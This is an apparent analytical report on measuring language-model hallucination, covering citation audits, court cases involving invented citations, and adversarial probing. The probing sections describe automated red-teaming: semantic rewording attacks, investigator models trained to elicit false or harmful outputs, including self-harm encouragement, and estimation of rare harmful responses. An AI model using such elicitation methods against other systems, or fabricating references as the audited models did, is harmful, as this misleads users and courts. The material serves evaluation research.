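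The PubMed number was wrong in 37% of references, the title in 31% and the page numbers in 27%. These errors tended to occur together, so a reference with the wrong journal often had the wrong volume and pages too. If errors in the seven details had been independent, only about 15% of references would have been fully correct. Bernstein and colleagues suspect that ChatGPT blended studies with similar titles or overlapping authors, as it seemed more accurate on well-established studies with distinctive titles or authors. The researchers did not check whether the papers supported the answers, so they treat the 49% as an upper limit on reliability.

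Current rates can differ widely, as other medical audits show. In *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, which covers neurocritical care, 27% of the references from GPT and 50% of those from Grok did not exist. *Comparing AI chat tools and PubMed for medical literature searches* found invented citations from every chat tool it tested except OpenEvidence, a specialised medical assistant that may retrieve references through existing search features. Repeating the request barely changed the rate for the other tools, at least in short conversations.

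The most useful evidence on successive models comes from law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave about 100 legal drafting prompts to eight generations of the models behind free ChatGPT accounts. They checked more than 8,000 citations against CourtListener, a free database of court records, and Westlaw, a commercial one. The early GPT-4o models invented citations at a much lower rate than GPT-3.5, but GPT-5.1's rate was 6.57%, a statistically significant deterioration. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including less familiar ones that take longer to check.

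| Audit | Model | Task | References | Share counted as invented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-3.5 | Essays on general subjects | 222 | 55% |
| Walters and Wilder | GPT-4 | Essays on general subjects | 414 | 18% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-3.5 | Trials on shoulder injuries | 139 | 40% |
| Chelli and colleagues | GPT-4 | Trials on shoulder injuries | 119 | 29% |
| Linardon and colleagues | GPT-4o | Reviews on mental health | 176 | 20% |
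| Bernstein and colleagues | ChatGPT-5, search available | Orthopaedic guidelines | 2,736 | 7% |
| Liu, Stammbach and Henderson | GPT-5.1 | Legal drafting | over 8,000 across eight models | 7% |

The audits in the table differ in their subjects, definitions and access to search, so the steady progress it seems to show is uncertain. The comparisons between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the series of eight legal tests, are more reliable because the prompts stayed the same.

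### Legal research tools sold as free of hallucination

In 2023 and 2024, the two dominant American suppliers of legal research, LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, sold AI tools that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a database for relevant documents and passes them to a language model with the question. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and a Thomson Reuters executive said that retrieval reduced hallucination "to nearly zero".

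In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) used 202 queries to test directly whether advertised reductions in hallucination hold on questions the developers did not choose. They registered the queries publicly before the evaluation, so they could not select the ones on which the tools did badly. However, not all the queries were new, since 20 came from an existing legal benchmark and 20 from bar exam practice questions.

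Eighty of the questions were general research questions, on topics such as legal doctrine or what a court had decided. Another 70 depended on the jurisdiction or on recent changes in the law, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise. Legal experts graded the responses by hand. Another grader, who had not seen their labels, agreed with them on 85% of a sample of 48.

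Magesh and colleagues counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support its claim. They counted refusals and correct answers without citations as incomplete. The last column of the table leaves out incomplete responses.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
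| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | about 20% | 62% | 17% | about 46% |

All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without a database, but their rates were still well above zero. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI's overall hallucination rate only because it gave so many incomplete responses.

Part of Westlaw's higher hallucination rate comes from the length of its answers, which averaged 350 words against 219 for Lexis+ AI. If Lexis+ AI had written answers as long as Westlaw's with the same risk of error per word, about 26% of them would have contained a hallucination. Length could therefore explain roughly half of the gap.

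Many of the errors involved real cases. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI offered a real case by another judge. Westlaw's tool sometimes reported the opposite of what a court had decided. Stanford HAI's *AI on Trial* (2024), a summary of the study, argues that such errors may be worse than invented cases, because the citation looks authoritative and the reader has to study the source to find the problem.

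The vendors objected on several grounds. LexisNexis told LawNext, in *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024), that the researchers had defined hallucination more broadly than it did. Its own promise covered only linked citations, which lead to real documents. Magesh and colleagues replied that under such a narrow definition, a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in answer to every question would be free of hallucination. This is a good reply to the marketing claim, but the researchers' broader definition means that the 17% is not a rate of invented cases. LexisNexis added that it had released an improved version in late April 2024, just after the tests.

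Thomson Reuters complained that the first version of the study had tested the wrong product. Ask Practical Law AI searches only a collection of practical guides, and the company had designed it to decline questions outside them. The researchers said that Thomson Reuters had refused three requests for access to the Westlaw tool. They later gained access and tested it on the same queries, and it hallucinated about twice as often as Ask Practical Law AI.

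Thomson Reuters also argued that the queries were unrepresentative. Mike Dahn, its head of Westlaw product management, wrote that the study included types of question the company rarely or never saw, and that it had measured accuracy of about 90% in its own tests "based on how our customers use it". Magesh and colleagues conceded that their figure did not estimate the hallucination rate across all lawyers' queries. They were testing whether retrieval had solved the problem, and only the vendors knew what users typically asked.

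The mix of questions alone probably cannot explain the gap between Thomson Reuters's 90% accuracy figure and the study's 42%. If the Westlaw tool had answered 90% of the 80 general research questions accurately, an overall score of 42% would mean it got only about 10% of the other 122 right. Yet it hallucinated on all four types of question, and its accuracy was highest on the false-premise questions, which are the least typical of ordinary legal work. Differences in grading may explain some of the gap, because the study did not count a correct answer as accurate if it lacked a citation. Thomson Reuters did not publish its questions with the 90% figure, so outsiders could not check what caused the gap.

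The rates are for products from spring 2024. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) points out that the study did not cover LexisNexis's Protégé, released in January 2025, or Thomson Reuters' CoCounsel, released that August.

### Invented cases in court

In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan penalised two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, has since built a database of similar incidents. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) describes the database as tracking court decisions about such material, so it would omit a filing that no judge commented on.

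Stanford CIS's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* counts 712 decisions worldwide, about 90% of them from 2025. Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026) reports that the total had passed 2,000 by November 2026. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) counts 1,058 of these cases as American at the start of June 2026, with about 60% involving people who represented themselves and 40% involving lawyers. Lee's *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026) reports that a separate British tracker reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October.

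These counts have risen while developers were reporting lower hallucination rates, but this doesn't show that the reductions failed to transfer. Suppose litigants ask chatbots for a million case citations in one year, the chatbots invent 20% of them, and one invented citation in a thousand leads to a reported decision. That makes 200 decisions. If requests then rise to 10 million and the invented share falls by 70%, to 6%, there will be 600 decisions, three times as many.

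Nobody knows the number of requests, but use has clearly grown. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates at American law firms said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. The filings seldom show which model produced a citation, so the same total can include citations from an old free model and a new paid one.

The share of invented citations that courts discover has probably changed too. Opposing lawyers have learned they can claim the cost of exposing them, and one Illinois firm and its partner had to pay $59,500. The number of recorded cases also depends on the people who collect them. Charlotin told Bloomberg Government, in *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges*, that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much".

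### Invented references in research papers

Research papers are easier to study than court filings because anyone can download millions of them and check every reference, not just those that someone has complained about. The largest audit, *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), examined 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN, which host preprints (papers posted before peer review), and from PubMed Central, which holds published biomedical articles.

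Zhao and colleagues searched for each cited title in large bibliographic databases, used a language model to filter out references to non-academic sources, and looked up the rest on Google Scholar. Some references always fail such a search because of odd formatting or gaps in the databases, so the researchers counted only the excess over the share that failed before ChatGPT. By August 2025, the excess was 0.39% of references on arXiv, 0.21% on bioRxiv, 1.91% on SSRN and 0.27% in PubMed Central. If the trend continued to the end of the year, these collections would have gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

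This method estimates the total number of invented references without identifying them individually. It assumes that ordinary mismatches would have stayed at their earlier level, and it counts only titles that do not exist, so it misses wrong details and unsupported claims. The link between the excess and AI is fairly strong, since the excess was larger in fields and papers whose writing showed more signs of AI use.

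Screening removed only a minority of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of those in arXiv submissions passed the site's moderators. Among bioRxiv preprints that later appeared in journals, 85.3% of the invented references remained in the published version.

A study in *The Lancet* by Topaz and colleagues (2026) gives much lower figures. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) reports that the study found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 biomedical papers. One paper in 2,828 contained such a reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026. Both studies found a steep rise, but Zhao and colleagues' rate for PubMed Central is about one invented reference for every seven papers, roughly 40 times the *Lancet* figure for 2025. One reason may be that the *Lancet* study verified only references with a DOI or PubMed number, which invented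 references may often lack.

An audit can also greatly overcount invented citations. In *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, İlter (2026) corrects his initial finding that 17.0% of the citations in 50 survey papers on language models led to no real work. After he went back to the original bibliographies and checked the doubtful cases by hand, only 13 of 9,012 references (0.14%) turned out to be invented, and 11 of those were in two papers. Most of the citations he first flagged were real works that his software had misread from PDF files. Zhao and colleagues' baseline guards against such errors if their rate stays constant over time.

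Other auditors confirm each case by hand, which gives lower but more reliable counts. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), which audits computing education research, counts a reference as invented only if repeated manual searches fail and some of its details are demonstrably false. According to *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026), the detection company GPTZero scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 invented references in 53 of them. Three to five reviewers had read each paper. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-processing conferences over 2024 and 2025, half of them at the most recent conference.

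These studies divide the number of invented references by the number of published references, not by the number that users requested from a model, so the same published rate is compatible with very different models. If a model invents 7% of its references and nobody checks them, arXiv's rate of 0.39% would mean that about 6% of all references came from that model. If the model invents 20%, the share would be about 2%. Authors who check and delete invented references also lower the published rate without any change in the model.

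### Comparing factual questions with citations

Calculating a transfer ratio from factual questions to citations requires four hallucination rates, one for each kind of prompt on both an older and a newer version of the same model. None of the audits described above provides all four, although another study may. Magesh and colleagues included some factual questions but tested only one version of each tool. Walters and Wilder compared two versions, as did Chelli and colleagues, but both studies tested only references.

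Bernstein and colleagues found that ChatGPT-5 invented 7.1% of its references, and they cite an earlier audit in which GPT-4o mini invented 7.9% of its references on hip fractures. They warn against comparing the two rates because the prompts, guidelines and search settings differed. Dividing this 10% relative reduction by an improvement on SimpleQA from another study would therefore not give a reliable estimate of transfer.

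Among these audits, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson come closest to measuring transfer because they tested eight successive models on the same legal prompts. GPT-5.1 did worse on these prompts than an earlier model, so the transfer ratio for that pair would be negative if GPT-5.1 had improved on a factual benchmark. Testing the same eight models on a fixed set of factual questions, with the same access to search, would supply the missing hallucination rates.

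## Adversarial probing for fabrications the benchmark missed

Benchmarks and citation audits test every model on the same list of prompts, so a model with a lower hallucination rate may still fabricate on prompts outside the list. In adversarial probing, people or programs search for prompts that make a model fabricate. They use the result of each attempt to choose the next, and can reach topics and wordings that the developer never tested. However, because the search targets failures, it does not show how often ordinary users would run into them.

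### Catching a model out by hand

A human prober usually picks a subject where the model may be weak, asks a question, checks the answer against a reliable source and adjusts the next question based on the result. The questions about Kalai's dissertation and the fictional Judge Wilgarten were probes of this kind.

*Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury et al., 2025) notes that people have discovered many surprising model behaviours through open-ended conversation, but that this is expensive and hard to scale. People also seldom record failed attempts, so human probing rarely gives a success rate.

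### Rewording a question without changing its meaning

In *SECA*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2025) automated the search for wordings that make a model answer incorrectly. They started with multiple-choice questions that the model answered correctly. A small language model wrote several rewordings of each question, and a program measured how likely the target model was to choose the most tempting wrong option for each one. A stronger model then checked that the most promising rewordings and the original implied each other, that nothing essential had been added or left out, and that the correct answer was unchanged. The best rewordings that passed were reworded again in the next round. For example, "What is the value of p in 24 = 2p?" could become "If doubling the value of p results in 24, what is p?"

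The test used 347 questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions. An attack succeeded if the model chose a wrong option and then gave an explanation that contained false information or misrepresented the question. The table shows the share of questions with at least one success in 30 tries. GCG is an older method that swaps individual words or word fragments.

| Target model | Original wording | SECA rewording | GCG |
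|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-3B | 48% | 80% | 6% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 81% | 10% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 10% | 37% | 1% |

Allowing 30 tries makes all these models look less reliable than they would in a single exchange. A model that goes wrong in 2.3% of its responses to a question has about a 50% chance of going wrong at least once in 30 tries. The increase over the original wording is therefore more informative than the success rate.

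On two commercial models, GPT-4o-Mini and GPT-4.1-Nano, the original wording elicited hallucinations on fewer than 10% of questions in most subjects, and SECA's rewording raised this rate by at least 20 percentage points in most of them. Rewording had less effect in a few subjects that depend on recall, including law and chemistry. Factual queries about a birthday or a reference also depend on recall, so SECA is better evidence that wording can disrupt reasoning than that it can make a model invent a fact it would otherwise state correctly.

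By a standard measure of how predictable a text is, the rewordings read about as naturally as the original questions, whereas GCG produced gibberish. They were usually longer, though, with a more varied vocabulary. It is less certain that they kept the original meaning. The automatic checker found no changes in meaning, but Liang and colleagues had used the same checker to select the rewordings. Two people reviewed a sample, and of the pairs the checker had marked as equivalent, one reviewer agreed with only 77% and the other with 68%. If a third of the successful attacks on Qwen-2.5-7B had actually changed the question, the attack success rate would fall from 37% to about 25%, still well above 10%.

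Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026), in *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks*, applied the idea to written answers based on a supplied document, changing only the wording of the question. GPT-5-mini's answers on one general data set were all faithful to the document at first, but the SECA-style search found a rewording that produced an unfaithful answer for 24% of the questions. On another data set, FaithEval, the search succeeded on 70% of the questions the model had first answered faithfully.

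These figures are higher than the model's actual rate of fabrication. FaithEval uses documents designed to contradict common knowledge, so an answer that departs from the document may be true. Sharma and colleagues classified the failures this search found in commercial models and labelled only 10.7% as unsupported or fabricated content. About 23% were abstentions or hedged answers, and 29% were errors of reasoning.

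Their results also allow a rough calculation of transfer to reworded questions. Llama-3.2-1B gave unfaithful answers to 34% of questions about financial documents in their original wording, and the larger Llama-3.1-8B did so for 6.5%, a relative reduction of 81%. After a SECA-style search for the worst rewording, the rates were 56% and 38%, a relative reduction of 32%. The transfer ratio, 32% divided by 81%, is about 0.4. This is a useful illustration, but it does not measure how well a reduction in fabrication transfers. It compares two sizes of model instead of successive versions, and more than half of the failures the search found were abstentions, because it steered models towards the phrase "Unable to answer".

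### Training one model to investigate another

Rewording a known question produces a prompt close to the original. Li and colleagues instead trained an "investigator model" that takes a description of a behaviour and writes new prompts meant to produce it.

They began by collecting ordinary prompts and recording the target model's responses. They then trained the investigator to guess each prompt from its response. Next, the investigator wrote several prompts for each desired response, and a program measured which of them made that response most likely. Further training favoured the more effective prompts. The investigator tended to reuse one trick, such as telling the target to repeat a sentence, so later rounds penalised prompts like those already found.

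To look for hallucinations in Llama-3.1-8B, Li and colleagues took 3,600 wrong answers from TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. One model wrote a response that would support each wrong answer, and a second model, the investigator, wrote prompts likely to produce that response. With 25 prompts per wrong answer, the full method succeeded for 85% of the answers. Combining the prompts from three rounds of training, 75 per answer, raised this to 93%. An investigator with only the initial training reached 82%, so most of the success did not depend on the later stages.

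The prompts were readable English, but their realism varied. To elicit the myth that red angers bulls, the investigator asked what visual and auditory cues matadors use to provoke a bull, which a student might well ask. For the false claim that a vampire's bite turns people into vampires, it wrote a first-person account of being bitten, and the model continued the story with details about an enzyme in vampire saliva. The judge counted this as a success, but most readers would call it fiction, not a false statement presented as fact. The judge was also Llama-3.1-8B, so the 85% is a fairly uncertain estimate of how often a user who wrote such prompts would be misinformed.

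An investigator model learns little when nearly every attempt fails, because it gets almost no reward. Transluce, a non-profit lab whose staff worked on these models, developed a remedy in *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* (2025). In the talk *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Transluce's Sarah Schwettmann explained that the method samples responses from a separate model and calculates a lower bound on how often the target shows the behaviour. Suppose the separate model writes 100 different responses that show the behaviour, and on a given prompt the target would produce one of those exact responses once in 10,000 tries. The target must then show the behaviour at least that often on that prompt. The investigator can use even a tiny bound to tell whether a new prompt is an improvement.

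According to a summary in 3Blue1Brown's *3b1b Talent*, Transluce used this bound to train agents against open models including Llama 4 and DeepSeek-V3. The agents found ordinary-seeming prompts that led models to encourage self-harm. The summary gives no success rates and does not cover invented facts.

The later catalogue *WeirdChat* by Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) covers more than 1,300 patterns of unexpected behaviour in six open models, all found by automated search with single prompts. Misinformation is one of the types they looked for. They also asked for many new responses to each kind of prompt, which makes it possible to tell flukes from dependable failures. Some behaviours appeared in 1% of responses and others nearly every time.

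### What a find proves, and what a failed search proves

A single confirmed fabrication is enough to refute a claim that a model never fabricates, or that a tool is "100% hallucination-free". It also refutes a claim that a developer has fixed a particular kind of question, if the prompt is of that kind. It does not give a frequency. The rate that users experience depends on two quantities for every possible prompt:

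hallucination rate in use = sum over all prompts of (share of queries that use the prompt) × (chance that the model fabricates on it)

Adversarial testers look for prompts that are likely to produce fabrications, regardless of how often users send them. For instance, a prompt that produces a fabrication 90% of the time but is only one query in ten million adds less than a tenth as much to the overall fabrication rate as a prompt that produces one 1% of the time but is one query in ten thousand.

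Someone also has to confirm each find, because an automated search will exploit the judge's mistakes as readily as the model's. In an early version of *WeirdChat*, the judge counted advice to apply ice to the skin as encouragement of self-harm. If a judge wrongly marked 1% of true answers as fabricated, and its mistakes were independent, a search that tried 100 prompts on a model that never fabricated would still have a 63% chance of reporting a find. Chowdhury and colleagues had people review the finds and revised the judge's instructions until its labels agreed with the reviewers'.

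A search that finds no fabrications is hard to interpret, because the model may be reliable or the search may be weak. Researchers can check the search by planting known faults and counting how many it finds. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an automated agent uncovered 7 of 10 behaviours that researchers had implanted in test models. Researchers could test a search for fabrications this way by training a model to state certain false facts. But real faults may be harder to find than planted ones, so the recovery rate is only a rough guide.

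A stronger search can change which model looks better. *BLOOM-WILT* describes a method for finding rare misbehaviour in conversations. It beat an earlier auditing method in 30 of 32 combinations of model and behaviour, and overturned the earlier safety ranking of the models. A developer that reports fewer fabrications in a new model should therefore run the same search, with the same number of attempts, on the old one. Even then, the search may be better at finding one model's weaknesses than the other's.

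Random samples are different, because a run without failures sets a limit on the rate. If a model fabricates on a proportion p of prompts, the chance of seeing no fabrications in n randomly chosen prompts is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate still compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one for which this chance equals 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If a tester finds no fabrications in 300 prompts, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%. At a million such prompts a day, that would be 10,000 fabrications a day. The tester would need about 300,000 prompts without a fabrication to lower that upper limit to one in 100,000.

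This bound holds only for the population from which the tester drew the prompts, and only if the grader catches every fabrication. If the grader misses half of them, the bound doubles to 2%. The bound also does not apply to 300 failed attempts by a prober, because the prober did not pick the prompts at random. Those prompts might be harder than ordinary ones, in which case the true rate is probably lower, or they might all concern the same few subjects.

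### Why saved failures make the next model look better

Testers often save the prompts that elicited fabrications and use them to test the next model. This can make the next model look better when it isn't. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of fabricating on each of 1,000 prompts. In one run it fabricates on about 200 of them, and the tester keeps those 200. If the next model is identical, it will fabricate on about 40 of them. The rate seems to have fallen from 100% to 20% because the tester kept only the prompts the first model had failed.

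Re-running the old model on the saved prompts corrects this, because the second run doesn't depend on the luck that put the prompts in the set. The old model will also fail about 40 the second time, so the comparison will correctly show no change.

It does not remove a bias towards the old model's particular weaknesses. Suppose instead that the old model always fails the same 200 prompts, and a new model also has a fixed set of 200 failures, unrelated to the old model's. About 40 prompts will be in both sets. In both rows of the table, each model fails 20% of the full 1,000 prompts, so the true improvement is zero.

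| Cause of the failures | Old model, first run | Old model, re-run | New model | Apparent cut from first run | Apparent cut from re-run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 200 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80% | 0% |
| Fixed weak spots that differ between the models | 200 of 200 | 200 of 200 | 40 of 200 | 80% | 80% |

If the old model fails on the same prompts every time, re-running it doesn't change the result. The saved set still leaves out the 160 prompts on which only the new model fails, because nobody searched for them. Real prompt sets probably produce both consistent and random failures, so re-running the old model removes only part of the false improvement.

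The tester could avoid the remaining bias by running both models on all 1,000 prompts. If the original prompts are no longer available, the tester could instead search for the new model's failures just as hard and combine the two sets. In the example, the combined set would have 360 prompts, and each model would fail 200 of them. This 56% failure rate would still be far above the true 20%, but the comparison between the models would be fair.

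A search for prompts can closely fit the model it was run on. Li and colleagues also trained investigators to make Llama-3.1-8B produce specific harmful sentences. The resulting prompts succeeded for 98.8% of the sentences on that model, 75.8% on a larger Llama model and 11.9% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If these prompts were used as a benchmark, Claude's rate would appear 88% lower than that of Llama-3.1-8B. Some of that difference is probably real, but some exists because the search was for prompts that worked on Llama-3.1-8B.

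The same problem affects user-flagged prompts, which are real conversations kept for testing because a user reported a factual error in an earlier model's answer. SECA selected in the opposite direction, starting with questions on which every target model had favoured the right answer, so chance alone would produce some new errors. Liang and colleagues controlled for this by also trying each question 30 times in its original wording.

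### Turning a search into a rate

Several research groups have tried to estimate how often a model does something rare without waiting to observe it. Their methods address different unknowns, such as the worst prompt in a large collection, the chance of failure on one prompt, or the share of prompts that cause a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast how a model will behave over many more prompts than anyone has tested. They measure each prompt's elicitation probability, the chance that a response to it shows a given behaviour. A prompt with a probability of 1% will usually look safe in a single test, but it is still riskier than one with a probability of 0.001%.

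The forecast relies on how the largest of these probabilities grow with the number of prompts. Each probability p is first converted to a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

Among the highest scores, the relationship with the number of prompts n is often close to a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψ + b

Here ψ is the score that only one prompt in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend the line to larger values of n.

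For example, suppose that in a test of 1,000 prompts, one in 100 has a probability above 1% and one in 1,000 has a probability above 5%. The corresponding scores are −1.53 and −1.10, so each tenfold increase in the number of prompts adds 0.43. The line predicts that one prompt in 10,000 has a probability above 14%, and one in 100,000 above 28%. A developer could see from the smaller test that a larger deployment would probably include prompts that fail fairly often.

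Most of the experiments concerned requests for instructions to make dangerous substances. Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast results for up to 90,000 prompts, or up to 500,000 when forecasting the chance of at least one failure. The table gives their average errors as multiples, converted from a logarithmic scale, and compares their method with a simpler one that assumes the scores follow a bell curve.

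| Forecast | Typical error of the main method | Typical error of the simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Probability for the worst prompt | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of prompts above a set probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one failure (from 1,000 prompts) | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

These errors are large, although many of the probabilities were tiny. The forecast for the worst prompt was within a factor of ten 72% of the time and too low in 34% of cases. In a smaller experiment that counted any response containing a key piece of the instructions, the average error for the worst prompt was only a factor of about 1.5. The method assumes that later prompts come from the same source as the tested ones, so it covers a change in scale but not a distribution shift. Jones and colleagues did not test it on factual errors.

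Measuring a very small elicitation probability takes many responses to the same prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce this cost with importance sampling. They alter the target model's activations so that it misbehaves more often, collect responses from the altered model, and correct for the difference:

estimated probability = average of h × (probability of the response under the original model ÷ probability under the altered model)

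The value of h is 1 if a judge finds the behaviour in the response and 0 if not. Suppose the altered model fabricates in 250 of 500 responses, and the original model is 0.002 times as likely as the altered one to write each of those 250. The original's estimated fabrication rate is then 250 × 0.002 ÷ 500, or one in 1,000. Sampling 500 responses directly from the original would typically find one fabrication or none.

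Importance sampling is the only one of these estimation methods that researchers tried on hallucination, in a small trial with 20 leading questions and two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. It matched or beat ordinary sampling at every sample size when compared with reference values from 10,000 responses per question. Its advantage was smaller than for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), because the models hallucinated more often and ordinary sampling already worked fairly well. Angell and colleagues say they needed prompts with a noticeable chance of failure, so the results are not an estimate of the hallucination rate on typical questions. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which outsiders do not have for leading commercial models.

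They then forecast results for unseen prompts, but only for harmful requests. If F(τ) is the share of prompts whose probability of failure is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a failure probability above τ is 1 − F(τ)ⁿ. Their forecasts matched the results closely. However, the test used 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and split them at random, so most requests had rewordings on both sides of the split, and the forecasts were tested on new wordings more than on new requests.

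Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often inputs lead to a given output. The models had only one to four layers, and the inputs were randomly drawn word fragments. Each output was a single fragment that appeared for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. One approach searches for inputs that produce the output and corrects the estimate for having searched, much as Angell and colleagues do with responses. Another extrapolates from the model's internal values on ordinary inputs, so it can give an estimate even if no one finds an example. The search-based approach was usually more accurate, and both beat ordinary sampling.

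They scored each estimate q against the true probability p using p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. The penalty is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high, which suits safety work, where missing a danger is usually worse than a false alarm. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes a new family of scoring rules for the same problem. Its estimator breaks a rare event into a series of more common steps. For example, a one-in-a-million chance could be the product of six steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. Neither work tests factual errors.

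Methods for rare events may be of limited use for factual queries at present, because fabrication is usually not rare. When a model answers several percent of questions wrongly, a few hundred random prompts are enough to estimate the rate reasonably well. Forecasting the worst prompt is also uninformative if some questions already produce a wrong answer almost every time. The methods would be more useful for very rare errors, such as citations of nonexistent works by a model with a reliable search tool.

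### Is probing the real test, or a test of prompts nobody sends?

Supporters of probing argue that a fixed benchmark can't establish how a model behaves on unseen prompts, partly because developers may have tuned the model to the benchmark. A search that adapts to each model is much harder to prepare for. Angell and colleagues point out that people query language models billions of times a day, so even very unlikely failures will occur. Wu and Hilton add that inputs that are rare in testing can become common when the circumstances of use change.

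Small changes in wording also affect a model's responses outside deliberate attacks. Angell and colleagues had another model reword harmful requests in ordinary ways, without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the probability of a harmful response by several orders of magnitude. In one case it rose from less than one in a million to 19%. If rewording has a similar effect on factual questions, a benchmark with one wording per question would miss much of what users experience.

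One objection to adversarial probing is that a determined search will always find something, and what it finds may never matter. Jones and colleagues argue that optimising a prompt can uncover failures too rare to come up in practice, but can also miss common ones if it searches in the wrong place. There is some evidence that difficult prompts are a poor guide to ordinary use. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that challenging prompts gave the right direction in only 7 of 13 comparisons with production rates, about as good as chance, while a simulation of ordinary use did so in 12. The comparisons were few and covered misbehaviour generally, not fabrication specifically.

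The criticism is probably weaker for factual questions than for other kinds of misbehaviour. Few people send elaborate prompts designed to extract weapons instructions, but specialists ask about obscure papers and minor court cases every day. A prober who looks for such questions may therefore write prompts similar to theirs. The criticism applies more strongly to prompts like the vampire story, where the failure depends on an unusual framing.

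Testers could combine the strengths of both approaches by searching for categories of question instead of single prompts. In Anthropic's abstractive red-teaming, one model proposes a category of query and another writes realistic examples of it, using public collections of real conversations as a guide. A third model scores how reliably the category leads to bad behaviour. If a model often fabricated in one category, testers could measure the rate on random prompts from it and estimate from usage data how many people ask such questions. The method looks for departures from a model's intended character, so testers would have to adapt it to find factual errors.

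The tool *Bloom* by Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) already reports how often a chosen behaviour appears across automatically generated scenarios. But this rate applies only to those scenarios, and changing how the tool generates them could change the rate even if the model stays the same.

None of these searches looked for invented references, which would make a good target because a program can look up each cited work in a bibliographic database instead of relying on a language model to recognise a falsehood. Such a search could show which subjects, formats or requested numbers of references lead a model to invent works. People would still have to check the results by hand, as in the citation audits.

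## Tests on real conversations, and how the definition of ordinary use changes the rate

People who write benchmarks or probe models have to guess what users will ask. A developer with many users can instead test a new model on conversations users have already had with an older one. OpenAI has published results from two kinds of such tests, one using conversations in which a user reported a factual error and the other using a random sample of ordinary chats.

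### Conversations that users flagged

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, after removing identifying details. It measured the share of responses with any error (the response-level hallucination rate) and the share that reproduced the specific error the user had flagged (the repetition rate).

The repetition rate and the response-level rate can differ widely. Suppose a new model answers 100 flagged conversations, repeats the flagged error in 15 and makes only new errors in another 25. Its repetition rate is 15%, but its response-level rate is 40%. A low repetition rate could mean that the developer taught the model the facts users had complained about, which would not help with other arbitrary facts. The response-level rate is therefore the better guide to transfer.

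OpenAI found that Astra made substantially fewer factual errors than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and was significantly less likely to repeat flagged errors. The improvement was largest at the fastest settings, where the model reasons very little before answering. The benefit to users therefore depends partly on how many of them use those settings.

OpenAI warns that error rates on these conversations are much higher than in production traffic, the conversations people have with a deployed model, because it chose conversations that were especially prone to hallucination. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports the same kind of gap for content that OpenAI's policies forbid. On hateful content, GPT-5.1 gave unsafe responses to 15.9% of a set of prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved, but in production it did so in only 38 of every 100,000 replies, about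 400 times less often.

The relative reduction on flagged conversations can mislead too. A set of flagged conversations, like other sets of saved failures, favours the newer model, and it contains only errors that users noticed. Suppose a model gives 100 wrong dates and invents 100 references, and users report 20 of the dates but only 4 of the references, because few people look references up. References would then account for half of the errors but only a sixth of the flagged ones. A flagged set could therefore provide little information about citations even if it came entirely from real use.

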